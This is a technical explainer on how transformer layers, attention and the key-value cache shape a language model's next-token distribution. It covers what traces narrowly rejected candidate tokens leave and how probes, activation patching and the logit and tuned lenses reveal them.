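# How layers and attention change a language model's next-token distribution, and what traces rejected candidates leave

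## How a transformer computes its next token

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues point out in *PatchLens* (2026). From the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list that usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A simple rule then picks one token. Most of the rejected tokens never score high enough to be likely choices. A few score close to the chosen token, or rank first for part of the computation before later layers lower their scores.

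Interpretability researchers study what happens to these narrowly rejected tokens by examining the computations inside a network as well as its outputs. Nearly all the models in question are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a survey last updated in April 2026, finds that models from GPT-2 (2019) to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 share most of their structure. They differ mostly in how they encode word order, how they group their attention computations and which activation function they use. A single description therefore covers much of how these models work.

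### One decoding step

A decoding step runs the model once to choose one new token. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector per vocabulary entry. Each vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. At this point the vector for "in" contains no information about the Colosseum.

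The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two parts: attention and a feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). Neither part replaces the vector at a position. Each computes an update from it and adds the update back:

h_l = h_(l−1) + attention update + MLP update

Here h_l is the vector after layer l. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream; others call it the hidden state. Its final value is the original embedding plus everything the layers added. Whatever a component adds stays in the sum until a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

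Attention is the part that moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and add their results separately. A head at position "in" works like this:

1. It multiplies the vector at "in" by a query matrix, and the vector at every position up to and including "in" by a key matrix.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the head's dimension. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one.
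3. It multiplies each position's vector by a value matrix, averages the results using the weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at "in".

In symbols, with a_ij for the weight that position i gives to position j:

head update at i = Σ_(j≤i) a_ij · W_O W_V x_j

The condition j ≤ i means that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Queries and keys determine where the head reads, while values and the output matrix determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. Two heads may both put nearly all their weight on "Colosseum", yet one may write a vector that raises the score of "Rome" and the other a vector that lowers it. A plot of attention weights therefore can't show whether a head promoted a rejected candidate or suppressed it.

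The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result (these entries are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron as pairing an input pattern it responds to with an output vector it adds in proportion to its activation. Roughly, attention routes information between positions, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), rightly qualifies this account with "primarily" and "often".

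Some new models have several parallel residual streams instead of one. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) analyses DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters, 43 layers), which has four, with learned maps for reading from them, writing to them and mixing them. A typical attention or MLP layer effectively uses about two of the four, and the streams hardly mix in the upper half of the network. *GHC* (2026), a paper on the same family of designs, reports that several other recent models use a simpler version with no mixing. Layers in these models still add their updates to the streams, but methods designed for one vector per position need adapting.

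### From the last layer to a choice

After the last layer, L, the model normalises the residual stream. In the common version (RMSNorm) it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. It then applies the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector w_v for each vocabulary token v:

z_v = w_v · norm(h_L)

The number z_v is the token's logit. The model can compute logits at every position of the prompt, but only those at the last position affect the choice of the new token.

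Because h_L is a sum, the dot product splits into one term per component. Ferrando and colleagues write out this split without the final normalisation, so that each head and each MLP directly adds to or subtracts from every candidate's logit. The normalisation divides all the terms by a number that depends on the whole sum. A component can therefore shrink every logit, and so flatten the distribution, by adding a long vector in a direction that no w_v points along. Components also affect the logits indirectly, because later layers use the outputs of earlier ones.

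Softmax turns the logits into the next-token distribution:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three candidates matter after "The Colosseum is in".

| Candidate | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 4 | 54.6 | 0.71 |
| Italy | 3 | 20.1 | 0.26 |
| Paris | 1 | 2.7 | 0.04 |

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with scores of 3, 2 and 0, for which plain softmax gives the same probabilities as for "Rome", "Italy" and "Paris" here, about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If a late attention head subtracts 2 from the logit of "Rome", the probability of "Rome" falls to 0.24, while "Italy" rises to 0.67 and "Paris" to 0.09, even though their logits haven't changed. Because a candidate's probability may rise just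 because a rival was suppressed, researchers often measure the difference between two logits instead.

A decoding procedure outside the network chooses the token. Greedy decoding takes the highest logit, so it always returns Rome. Sampling draws at random from the distribution and returns Italy about one time in four. A sampler usually reshapes the distribution first. It divides the logits by a temperature, and a temperature below one shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. It may also keep only the k most probable tokens (top-k), or only the smallest set whose probabilities reach a total p (top-p). *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on decoding for reasoning models, gives the settings that Qwen3's makers recommend when the model reasons at length: temperature 0.6, k = 20, p = 0.95. At that temperature the three probabilities become 0.84, 0.16 and under 0.01. Rome and Italy together pass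 0.95, so the sampler removes Paris. The hidden state that produced the logits is the same whichever token the sampler returns.

The next decoding step begins by looking up the embedding of "Rome", as it would if a user had typed the word. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) describes the next input as "strictly coupled" to the discrete choice. The embedding doesn't record the probability of 0.71 or show that "Italy" was a strong candidate. If the sampler had drawn "Paris" at 0.04, the model would have used the same embedding as if "Paris" had been nearly certain. Later steps can also read the keys and values that the model stored at earlier positions (the key-value cache), so some trace of the other candidates may remain after the distribution is lost.

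*Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changed this input by replacing the chosen token's embedding with a blend of that embedding and those of its rivals, weighted by probability with extra weight on the chosen token. Without retraining, this raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points across four models of 27 to 49 billion parameters and four benchmarks of mathematics, code and science. Part of this small gain may come from tuning, because the method had one more setting to tune than ordinary sampling and the paper reported its best configuration on two of the benchmarks. When the embeddings were weighted by probability alone, results usually got worse, and the average for the model QwQ-32B fell from 72.9 to 61.0. The probabilities enter the next step as input only if someone adds a mechanism for it.

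### Presence and cause

How would anyone find out what the network holds about Italy after it has written "Rome"? Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, divide interpretability methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene in it. Observation can show that information is present. It takes an intervention to show that the information causes anything. Four methods do most of the work:

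- A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from hidden states. If it succeeds on new cases, it shows presence and says nothing about cause.
- *Ablation* removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average, and measures what changes in the model's output. It tests cause, in the sense of whether the behaviour needs that component.
- *Activation patching* copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. It tests cause: if the second run's output moves towards the first run's, the copied state was enough to move it.
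- *Steering* adds a chosen vector to hidden states to push the model's behaviour in one direction. It shows that the direction can cause a change, which is weaker than showing that the model relies on it when left alone.

A lens, which reads an intermediate hidden state as a ranking of vocabulary tokens, belongs with the probe on the observing side.

Lincroft and colleagues built a browser tool for running lenses and patching. In one of their examples, the token a lens ranked first did not predict the effect of patching. They took the layer-20 hidden state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, where the lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copied that state into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's completion changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

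Probes call for the most caution, because a rejected candidate is just the sort of thing that might sit in a hidden state without doing any work. Barez and colleagues warn that a representation can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation touches. A probe may also succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with its target, or, if it is complex enough, by doing the computation itself. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. A stronger test, amnesic probing, turns the probe into an intervention. If the probe detects its target along a direction w, researchers subtract that direction from the hidden state,

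h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

and look for a change in the model's behaviour. A change suggests that the model was using the information, provided that the subtraction did not damage something else along the way. No change settles little, since the network may hold the same information in a second place or reach the same output by another path. Ablation has the same weakness. Steering has a different one: a vector strong enough to change the output may act on several features at once, or through pathways that the model does not normally use.

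### Three claims about a rejected candidate

Suppose the sampler draws "Paris" after "The Colosseum is in", and two sentences later the model writes that it made a mistake and the city is Rome. Separate evidence is needed to show that the model already represented Rome as the answer when "Paris" was drawn, that this representation persisted until the correction, and that the model used it to make the correction.

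The weakest claim is that the rejected candidate is *recoverable*, meaning that an outside method can decode "Rome" from the model's internal state after the model has selected "Paris". A probe or a lens can establish this, given proper controls. The method must decode the candidate that was actually rejected, and it must do better than guessing a plausible alternative from the text alone, since anyone who reads "The Colosseum is in Paris" can guess Rome.

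A second claim is that the model *uses* the trace, meaning that altering the trace changes what the model does later. Testing this requires altering the trace without changing the written text, and checking that an equally large change in an unrelated direction has less effect.

The third claim is that the model uses the trace for *self-correction*, meaning that it revises something it has already written, without outside feedback. A trace could affect later word choice or the model's expressed confidence without helping to repair errors. A model can also repair an error without a trace. When it processes "The Colosseum is in Paris", it can compute "Rome" from its weights, just as it could if someone else had written the sentence. An experiment supports the third claim only if removing or changing the trace makes corrections fail or become rarer in runs where the model would otherwise correct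 itself.

Self-correction is also easy to confuse with within-pass revision, in which the leading candidate changes between layers of a single decoding step, before the model outputs a token. For example, a lens may show "Italy" in the lead at a middle layer and "Rome" at the last. This change need not involve an error. The model normally applies the unembedding only after the last layer, so "Italy" was never selected and leads only because a researcher applied a readout early. Self-correction starts from a token that is already in the text and that every later step takes as input. A model could therefore revise its leading candidate in every pass without ever correcting a word it had written.

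## What the architecture allows a rejected candidate to leave behind

A transformer's architecture alone sets some limits on what a rejected candidate can leave behind. What it can leave depends largely on how it was rejected and the layer at which it first appeared.

### Three ways to lower a candidate

Take the earlier example again, with logits of 4 for "Rome", 3 for "Italy" and 1 for "Paris". Each of these changes lowers the probability of "Rome":

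| Change | Logits | Rome | Italy | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 3, 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Subtract 2 from Rome | 2, 3, 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Add 2 to Italy | 4, 5, 1 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Halve every logit | 2, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Since only differences between logits matter, the odds between two tokens are:

p_Rome / p_Italy = exp(z_Rome − z_Italy)

Subtracting 2 from Rome's logit or adding 2 to Italy's moves this difference from 1 to −1, so odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of Rome become 2.7 to 1 in favour of Italy. However, lowering Rome's logit more than doubles the probability of Paris and leaves its odds against Italy unchanged, while raising Italy's logit cuts the probability of Paris by about two thirds and leaves its odds against Rome unchanged.

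Halving every logit has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of two. The ranking doesn't change, so greedy decoding still returns Rome, but a sampler returns Paris about one time in eight. Components that act through the final normalisation, including some neurons, have this effect.

Adding 2 to Italy's logit gives the same probabilities as subtracting 2 from every other token's logit, so nobody can tell from the next-token distribution alone whether a component lowered Rome's logit or raised Italy's. Inside the model, a component that lowers Rome's logit writes a vector that counts against Rome, while one that only raises Italy's leaves whatever earlier layers wrote in Rome's favour unchanged in the residual stream.

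Real components can't adjust one logit at a time, because a vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. Suppose a component lowers Rome's logit by adding −c · w_Rome to the normalised final state. The logit of every token v then changes by −c (w_v · w_Rome). If w_Italy has half as large a dot product with w_Rome as w_Rome has with itself, lowering Rome's logit by 2 also lowers Italy's by 1. The logits become 2, 2 and 1, and the probabilities 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, so Rome and Italy tie. An update in another direction might leave Italy's logit unchanged, but it would change other tokens' logits, because the remaining vocabulary vectors normally span the whole space and no update is perpendicular to all of them. A token whose logit falls along with Rome's may therefore have fallen only as a side effect of lowering Rome's.

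The same shortage of dimensions limits which distributions a model can produce. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) described this limit for earlier recurrent language models, but the argument applies to any model that ends in an unembedding and a softmax. Let A be the matrix of true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and let d be the size of the final hidden state. As *Sigsoftmax* (2018) states the theorem, if d < rank(A) − 1, then for any choice of parameters, the model's distribution differs from the true one in at least one context. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, but it means that some of a losing candidate's probability may result only from the final state having too few dimensions.

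### What later positions can read

The final hidden state determines the logit of every rejected candidate. No later position can read that state because of how the model fills its key-value cache.

The attention heads in layer l compute their keys and values from the hidden state h_(l−1), the output of the layer below, and the model caches them. When a later position reaches layer l, its heads read these cached keys and values, which gives them access to information from the earlier position's hidden state after l − 1 layers. Content that first appears in layer k's output, h_k, can therefore affect only the keys and values of layers k + 1 to L. The model makes no keys or values from the last layer's output, h_L, which it uses to compute the logits and then discards.

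Suppose a model has 32 layers, and "Rome" first appears as a candidate at layer 28, at the position of "in". The sampler draws "Paris". When the model processes "Paris", its first 28 layers cannot access what layer 28 wrote about Rome. Layer 29 can read it through attention, and then only that layer's MLP and the three remaining layers can process it. If Rome had first appeared at layer 31, only layer 32 could read it, and if it had first appeared at layer 32, no later position could read it.

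The limit is on how much further processing the content can receive, and it doesn't depend on distance in the text. A position 500 tokens later can read the same cached keys and values at layers 29 to 32. If layer 29 at "Paris" combines the trace of Rome with something else, the next position can read the result only from layer 30 up, and the position after that can build on it only from layer 31 up. After four such updates, the content has reached the top layer. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call such content "depth-frozen".

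Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, showed how this limitation lowers accuracy on toy tasks that require repeated updates. They gave small models a list of 100 moves and turns on a grid and asked for the final position. A standard transformer reached 68 percent accuracy. A modified model, in which every layer could read a mixture of all layers from earlier positions, reached 100 percent. On short programs with three variables, the standard model scored 33.7 percent with four layers and 47.4 percent with eight, compared with 99.1 percent for the modified model.

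The traces a rejected candidate leaves also depend on which layer suppresses it. Suppression removes the candidate from the residual stream from that layer on, but doesn't change the earlier cache entries. Suppose that in a 32-layer model, Rome leads from layer 20 until layer 30 subtracts it. The model computes the keys and values for layers 21 to 30 from states in which Rome still leads, and only those for layers 31 and 32 from states after the subtraction. The cache therefore reflects the model's intermediate rankings better than its final one, and if the suppression happens in layer 32, no cached entry reflects it.

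A candidate represented in the right hidden state still may not reach the cache. Elhage and colleagues note that each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream of a large model has thousands. If the key and value matrices of the upper layers discard the direction that represents Rome, those layers cache no trace of it. Even a cached value has an effect only when a later query puts weight on it.

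Information can return to the bottom of the network only through written text, and a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits. If the model goes on to write "or perhaps Rome", all 32 layers at later positions can work on Rome. If it never writes the word, the depth of the network limits how much step-by-step processing the trace can receive. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formalised this limit to estimate how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. For L layers, T tokens and a hidden state of D dimensions, the longest chain of computation that avoids written tokens grows as L(log T + log D), so more text lengthens it only logarithmically.

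Some new designs relax the limit. Wang and colleagues feed the previous position's final hidden state back into the first layer along with the chosen token. Their one-billion-parameter models match or approach standard models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. This is fair evidence that the discarded state holds something useful, though it doesn't show that the rejected candidates are the useful part. The final layer may not be the best source. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Latent Feedback*, varied which block supplied the feedback in two models and got the lowest loss from block 7 of 8 in one and block 8 of 10 in the other. The advantage over the final block was only about 0.004 nats, and each result came from a single run. They attribute it to the final state being specialised for predicting a token that the next position receives anyway.

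Other models run the same layers more than once. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, Nanbeige4.2-3B runs one stack of 22 layers twice and so behaves like a 44-layer model. For such looped models, the derivation has to count passes through layers. Content that layer 20 writes on the first pass can reach layer 3 at a later position on the second pass, provided the model caches each pass separately. OpenAI uses looping in part of its Astra model, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* The change in depth seems moderate. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as putting the depth of the company's frontier models "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

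### Why a trace adds no information to the text

Once training has fixed the parameters, the tokens determine every hidden state and every cached key and value. Sampling is random, but the outcome of each draw enters the network only as a token. Anyone who deletes the cache and runs the model again on the same text gets the same cache back, apart from rounding. In a standard transformer it makes no difference to the cache whether the model drew "Paris" or a user typed it, as long as the rest of the text is identical. (Wang and colleagues' design can be an exception, because it may process generated tokens with feedback and prompt tokens without.)

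The model could therefore use the text to recompute any information in a trace of Rome, and the trace isn't available any sooner than the recomputed result. If the model needs 28 layers to arrive at Rome, the next position could in principle repeat the computation and have Rome after layer 28, whereas it can't read the cached trace until layer 29. Reading the trace can, however, free the heads and neurons that would have repeated the computation to do something else.

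The dependence also runs the other way. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the final hidden state at the last position almost surely identifies the whole input. Their proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and considers the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's parameters θ:

f(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

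With smooth activation functions, f is real-analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw of parameters has zero probability of landing in. One setting of the parameters that separates the prompts is enough to rule out the first case. An attention head can do this by copying the token at the first position where the prompts differ. The last step shows that gradient descent can't move a continuous distribution of starting parameters onto the set where f is zero. Exceptions exist, but someone has to build them, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

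The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round, so searching for collisions gives better evidence about actual models. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-position states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike in any layer of any model tested. They also recovered the exact text of 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small, using the hidden states of all positions at one layer. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) also found no collisions in Llama-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers, and longer contexts brought the pairs that were hardest to distinguish closer together. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that invertibility holds only if the inputs are token sequences, not arbitrary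 vectors.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". Conversely, if a probe succeeds, the model has not necessarily computed the information. The hidden state at "Paris" determines the text, and the text determines the distribution after "in", including the logit of every rejected candidate. A decoder with enough computing power could recover the text from the hidden state, run the model on it and read off "Rome", even from a layer at which the model had not yet computed anything about Rome. Without some restriction on the decoder, every rejected candidate is recoverable, so the claim that a particular one is recoverable is uninformative. The claim becomes informative when the decoder is simple, such as a linear probe, and does better than an equally simple one that sees only the tokens.

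In ordinary running, the same text always produces the same cache, so observation alone cannot separate the effect of the trace from the effect of the words. Testing whether the model uses the trace therefore requires changing the trace while keeping the text fixed, as some experiments across decoding steps do.

### Computing ahead for later tokens

Later positions can read part of what an earlier one computed, which could save computation. Training may or may not lead models to store information for that purpose, and *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes the two possibilities. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one position because it will help later, even though it doesn't help there. With *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the present token, and the result happens to be useful at later positions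 too.

Ordinary training permits both, because an error at a later position also adjusts the computations at earlier positions that fed into it. Wu and colleagues removed this connection in what they call myopic training, so each position learned only from its own error. If models depend on pre-caching, models trained this way should do much worse.

In an artificial task, a transformer did learn to compute values for use at later positions. Each position received a random number x and a switch. The correct output was x when the switch was off and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions when it was on. Computing sin(10x) at x's own position doesn't help with the output there, but it may help with later outputs. With the switch on only 1 percent of the time, a two-layer transformer with ordinary training reached a loss of 0.096. One with myopic training reached 1.10, hardly better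 than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

The ordinary model also leaves a trace it doesn't use. Linear probes found sin(10x) for the current position in the final hidden state, but the current output didn't need it, and later positions could only get the value from the layer below. Probing only the final layer would therefore have found the value only where it was unused.

Language gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch and measured their loss on held-out text:

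| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions reduced the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. The myopic model kept 1.93 of that reduction, or 94 percent, so breadcrumbs alone provided nearly all the benefit. In the Pythia family, pre-caching became more important as model size increased, up to the largest model tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. That is small by current standards, and the Pythia runs started from models that had already had ordinary training, so their results are not directly comparable with the GPT-2 figures.

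*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested the question in Gemma 2, a later Google model, by training linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions ahead from a hidden state. The more a feature counted as pre-cached, the less these maps tended to rely on it, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. How far ahead the information extends also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on strings from a formal grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held substantial information about tokens much further ahead.

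None of these experiments measured rejected candidates, but a rejected candidate looks like a typical breadcrumb. The model has to score "Italy" to choose between it and "Rome", so any trace this leaves in the cache takes no extra computation. Training can also push later layers to read that trace, because text often returns to a word that was narrowly rejected. For example, "The Colosseum is in Rome" may well be followed by a comma and "Italy", and a model that used the trace there would be continuing a sentence that contained no error.

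## Reading a prediction from every layer

Researchers use a lens to find the layer at which "Rome" takes the lead in a real model, or the layer at which it loses it. Three lenses are in common use. Each takes the hidden state h_l after layer l and turns it into a distribution over the vocabulary, using the same last steps that the model applies to its final state:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(T_l(h_l)))

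W_U is the unembedding matrix. The lenses differ only in T_l, a map used in place of the layers the lens skips. The choice of map determines what the readout measures, and therefore which rejected candidates it can show.

### The logit lens

The logit lens leaves the state unchanged, so T_l(h_l) = h_l. Since the final state equals h_l plus everything the later layers add, this amounts to setting those additions to zero. The readout is what the model would predict if it skipped its remaining layers.

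In *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the method and tried it on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. The first layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and better guesses followed, often long before the last layer. Two of the examples show within-pass revisions. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", earlier layers ranked "oreceptor" first and later ones ranked the correct "oregressive" first. After "model with 175", some layers ranked "million" first and later ones ranked a comma first, but both were wrong because the actual text continued with "billion".

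A transformer's design doesn't guarantee that its middle layers will be readable in this way. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output, but the logit lens would produce gibberish at every layer except the last. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2's middle layers are readable. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, which tends to keep directions stable, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. Neither forces the layers to be readable, so when the logit lens returns nonsense, the information may still be there in another form.

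Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In BLOOM and the small model OPT-125M, the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read.

They also found a less visible fault. Even where the readouts look sensible, the logit lens favours some words over others regardless of the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the final distribution over a large body of text to get p, averaged the lens's readouts to get q, and computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two:

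KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p_v log(p_v / q_v)

The divergence, which is zero when the averages agree, was 4 or 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, so the final layer gives a typical word roughly 16 to 32 times the probability that the lens gives it. By contrast, the final distributions of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits.

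Such a bias can make a word look like a rejected candidate when the model never favoured it. If a lens overrates "Italy" at every middle layer in every text, "Italy" will seem to lead in the middle layers and lose at the end. A careful study therefore has to check how the same word ranks in unrelated texts.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) still chose the logit lens for *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* because they wanted to measure how close a state is to one that gives the answer directly, not what it would become after further processing. They gave models of up to 14 billion parameters short family stories ending in a phrase such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", where the right answer is one of fourteen words for relatives. In every model, at some layer about two thirds of the way up or later, the lens put very high probability on these words as a group. In the last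 few layers of almost every model, that probability fell and the distribution spread out again, and some right answers lost their lead. A runner-up's place in the final distribution may therefore come from changes in the last few layers, and not from how the candidates ranked at earlier layers.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a repair. It applies a learned affine map, meaning a matrix and a constant vector, at each layer:

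T_l(h_l) = A_l h_l + b_l

The vector b_l approximates what the later layers add on average, and the matrix A_l corrects for directions that change between layers. Training adjusts only A_l and b_l, leaving the model frozen, to minimise the average divergence KL(p ‖ q) between the model's final distribution p and the lens's readout q at the same position. Unlike the logit lens, the trained lens estimates what the model usually ends up predicting from states like the one being read.

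On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens came closer to the final distribution than the logit lens and had much less bias. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. They searched for the directions that most influenced the lens's readout and removed them from the model's hidden states. This tended to change the model's output disproportionately.

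The tuned lens's training objective rewards it for matching the winning candidate, though, which is a problem for anyone looking for candidates that lost. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper that proposes a rival lens, criticizes the tuned lens because it tends to "skip ahead" to the output. One of the paper's prompts requires the model to work out "Mars" to reach the answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 percent of the model's depth onwards. The logit lens was unreadable until about 58 percent, but then showed "Mars" before "red".

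A follow-up test used six sets of prompts, each built around a known intermediate word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The tuned lens recovered these words less well than the logit lens. It recovered almost none on two of the sets, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. The missing words were sometimes further down its list, ranked below predictions of the output. A tuned lens can therefore miss a candidate that the model represented, and it can show the winning token at a layer where the model had not yet computed it.

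### Guess, then refine

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, ran the tuned lens on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They used four open models with up to 8 billion parameters and grouped each layer's top-ranked token by how common it is in English. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the first layer's top tokens were among the ten most common, such as "the", compared with about 33 percent of the final predictions. Later layers replaced almost 80 percent of those common first-layer guesses and nearly all of the rare ones.

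Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". Early layers have gathered little context, so on this account the model first predicts frequent words, then replaces them as later layers gather more context.

However, the bets may come from the lens and not from the model. Suppose the first layer held no information at all about the next token. The best a tuned lens could then do is to ignore the state and return one fixed distribution q every time. Its average divergence from the final distributions would be

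constant − Σ_v p̄_v log q_v

where p̄_v is the average final probability of token v. This is smallest when q = p̄, so training would make the lens return the average frequencies of words, and common words would top the list in a model that had guessed nothing.

Gurnee and colleagues found something close to this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. In the first third of its layers, almost all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from b_l, which is the same for every input. Nobody has shown that the lenses for Gupta and colleagues' four models behave the same way, but those lenses were trained with the same objective.

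Gupta and colleagues ran several checks for bias in the tuned lens. When they used the logit lens instead, the early layers gave mostly rare tokens. They attribute this to the logit lens failing in early layers, which is plausible, since most of the vocabulary is rare and a meaningless readout will usually produce a rare token. They also found that the tuned lens gives common words about the same average probability as the final layer. This is weak evidence that the tuned lens is unbiased, because a lens that ignored its input would pass the same test perfectly.

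In their last and more informative check, they retrained the lens with "the" counting a thousandth as much in the loss, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. Its early lead is therefore unlikely to come only from the loss overweighting that one word, though other common words still counted in full and may have raised "the" along with them. The term b_l can't be the whole explanation either, because a lens that ignored its input would return the same top token at every position, and the actual readouts vary. The early states therefore hold some information about the next word, but an early lead for "the" is still poor evidence that the model ever treated it as a candidate.

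The evidence is stronger in the middle layers, where the readouts can be compared with an experiment that needs no lens. Gupta and colleagues gave the models tasks with a fixed set of answers, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, and SST, where the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In roughly the first half of the network, the valid options rose into the top ranks. In the second half, the top-ranked option changed. On MMLU it kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle layers, while on SST "positive" stayed ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer.

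They then tested this by activation patching, copying the hidden state at the answer position from an SST run into the same layer of an MMLU run. When they patched an early layer, Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter, so the later layers could still gather the MMLU options from the rest of the prompt. When they patched beyond a certain depth, the model answered the MMLU question with "positive" or "negative".

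The experiment confirms that the set of possible answers becomes fixed partway through the layers. It recorded only which set the answer came from, so it doesn't confirm that the model then chooses one answer from that set. A state that already contained a finished answer would have given the same result.

The lens also failed to predict the depth of the change in one of the four models. Gupta and colleagues estimated this depth as the first layer where the valid options fill the top ranks. The estimate matched the patching results in three models, but in Llama3-8B the word "neutral" took one of the top ranks on SST, although it wasn't an allowed answer. The lens's top-ranked words in the middle layers can therefore include a plausible word that isn't one of the options.

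The same study gives a rough idea of how late the model's final predictions emerge. In Pythia-6.9B, a predicted word such as "the" or "a" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, and a noun or verb at around layer 20. For correct answers three tokens long, the first token emerged at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. When a candidate emerges at layer 27 of 32, later positions have few layers left in which to use it. The true figure may be later still, because the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to later layers' predictions.

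### Ranks that settle in order

In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) studied what a model does after its top token stops changing. Using the logit lens, they counted rank k as settled at a layer if the token at that rank stayed the same in all later layers. In GPT2-XL, across 60,000 tokens of news text, rank 1 tended to settle first, then rank 2, and so on down to rank 5. In one example, "toy" settled at rank 1 at layer 44, "ball" at rank 2 at layer 45 and "ribbon" at rank 3 at layer 46.

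They explain this as a sequence of separate tasks, in which the model decides on one token and then switches internally to deciding the next. To support this, they trained a simple classifier to predict, from the hidden state alone, which rank the model was working on. It was right 91 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

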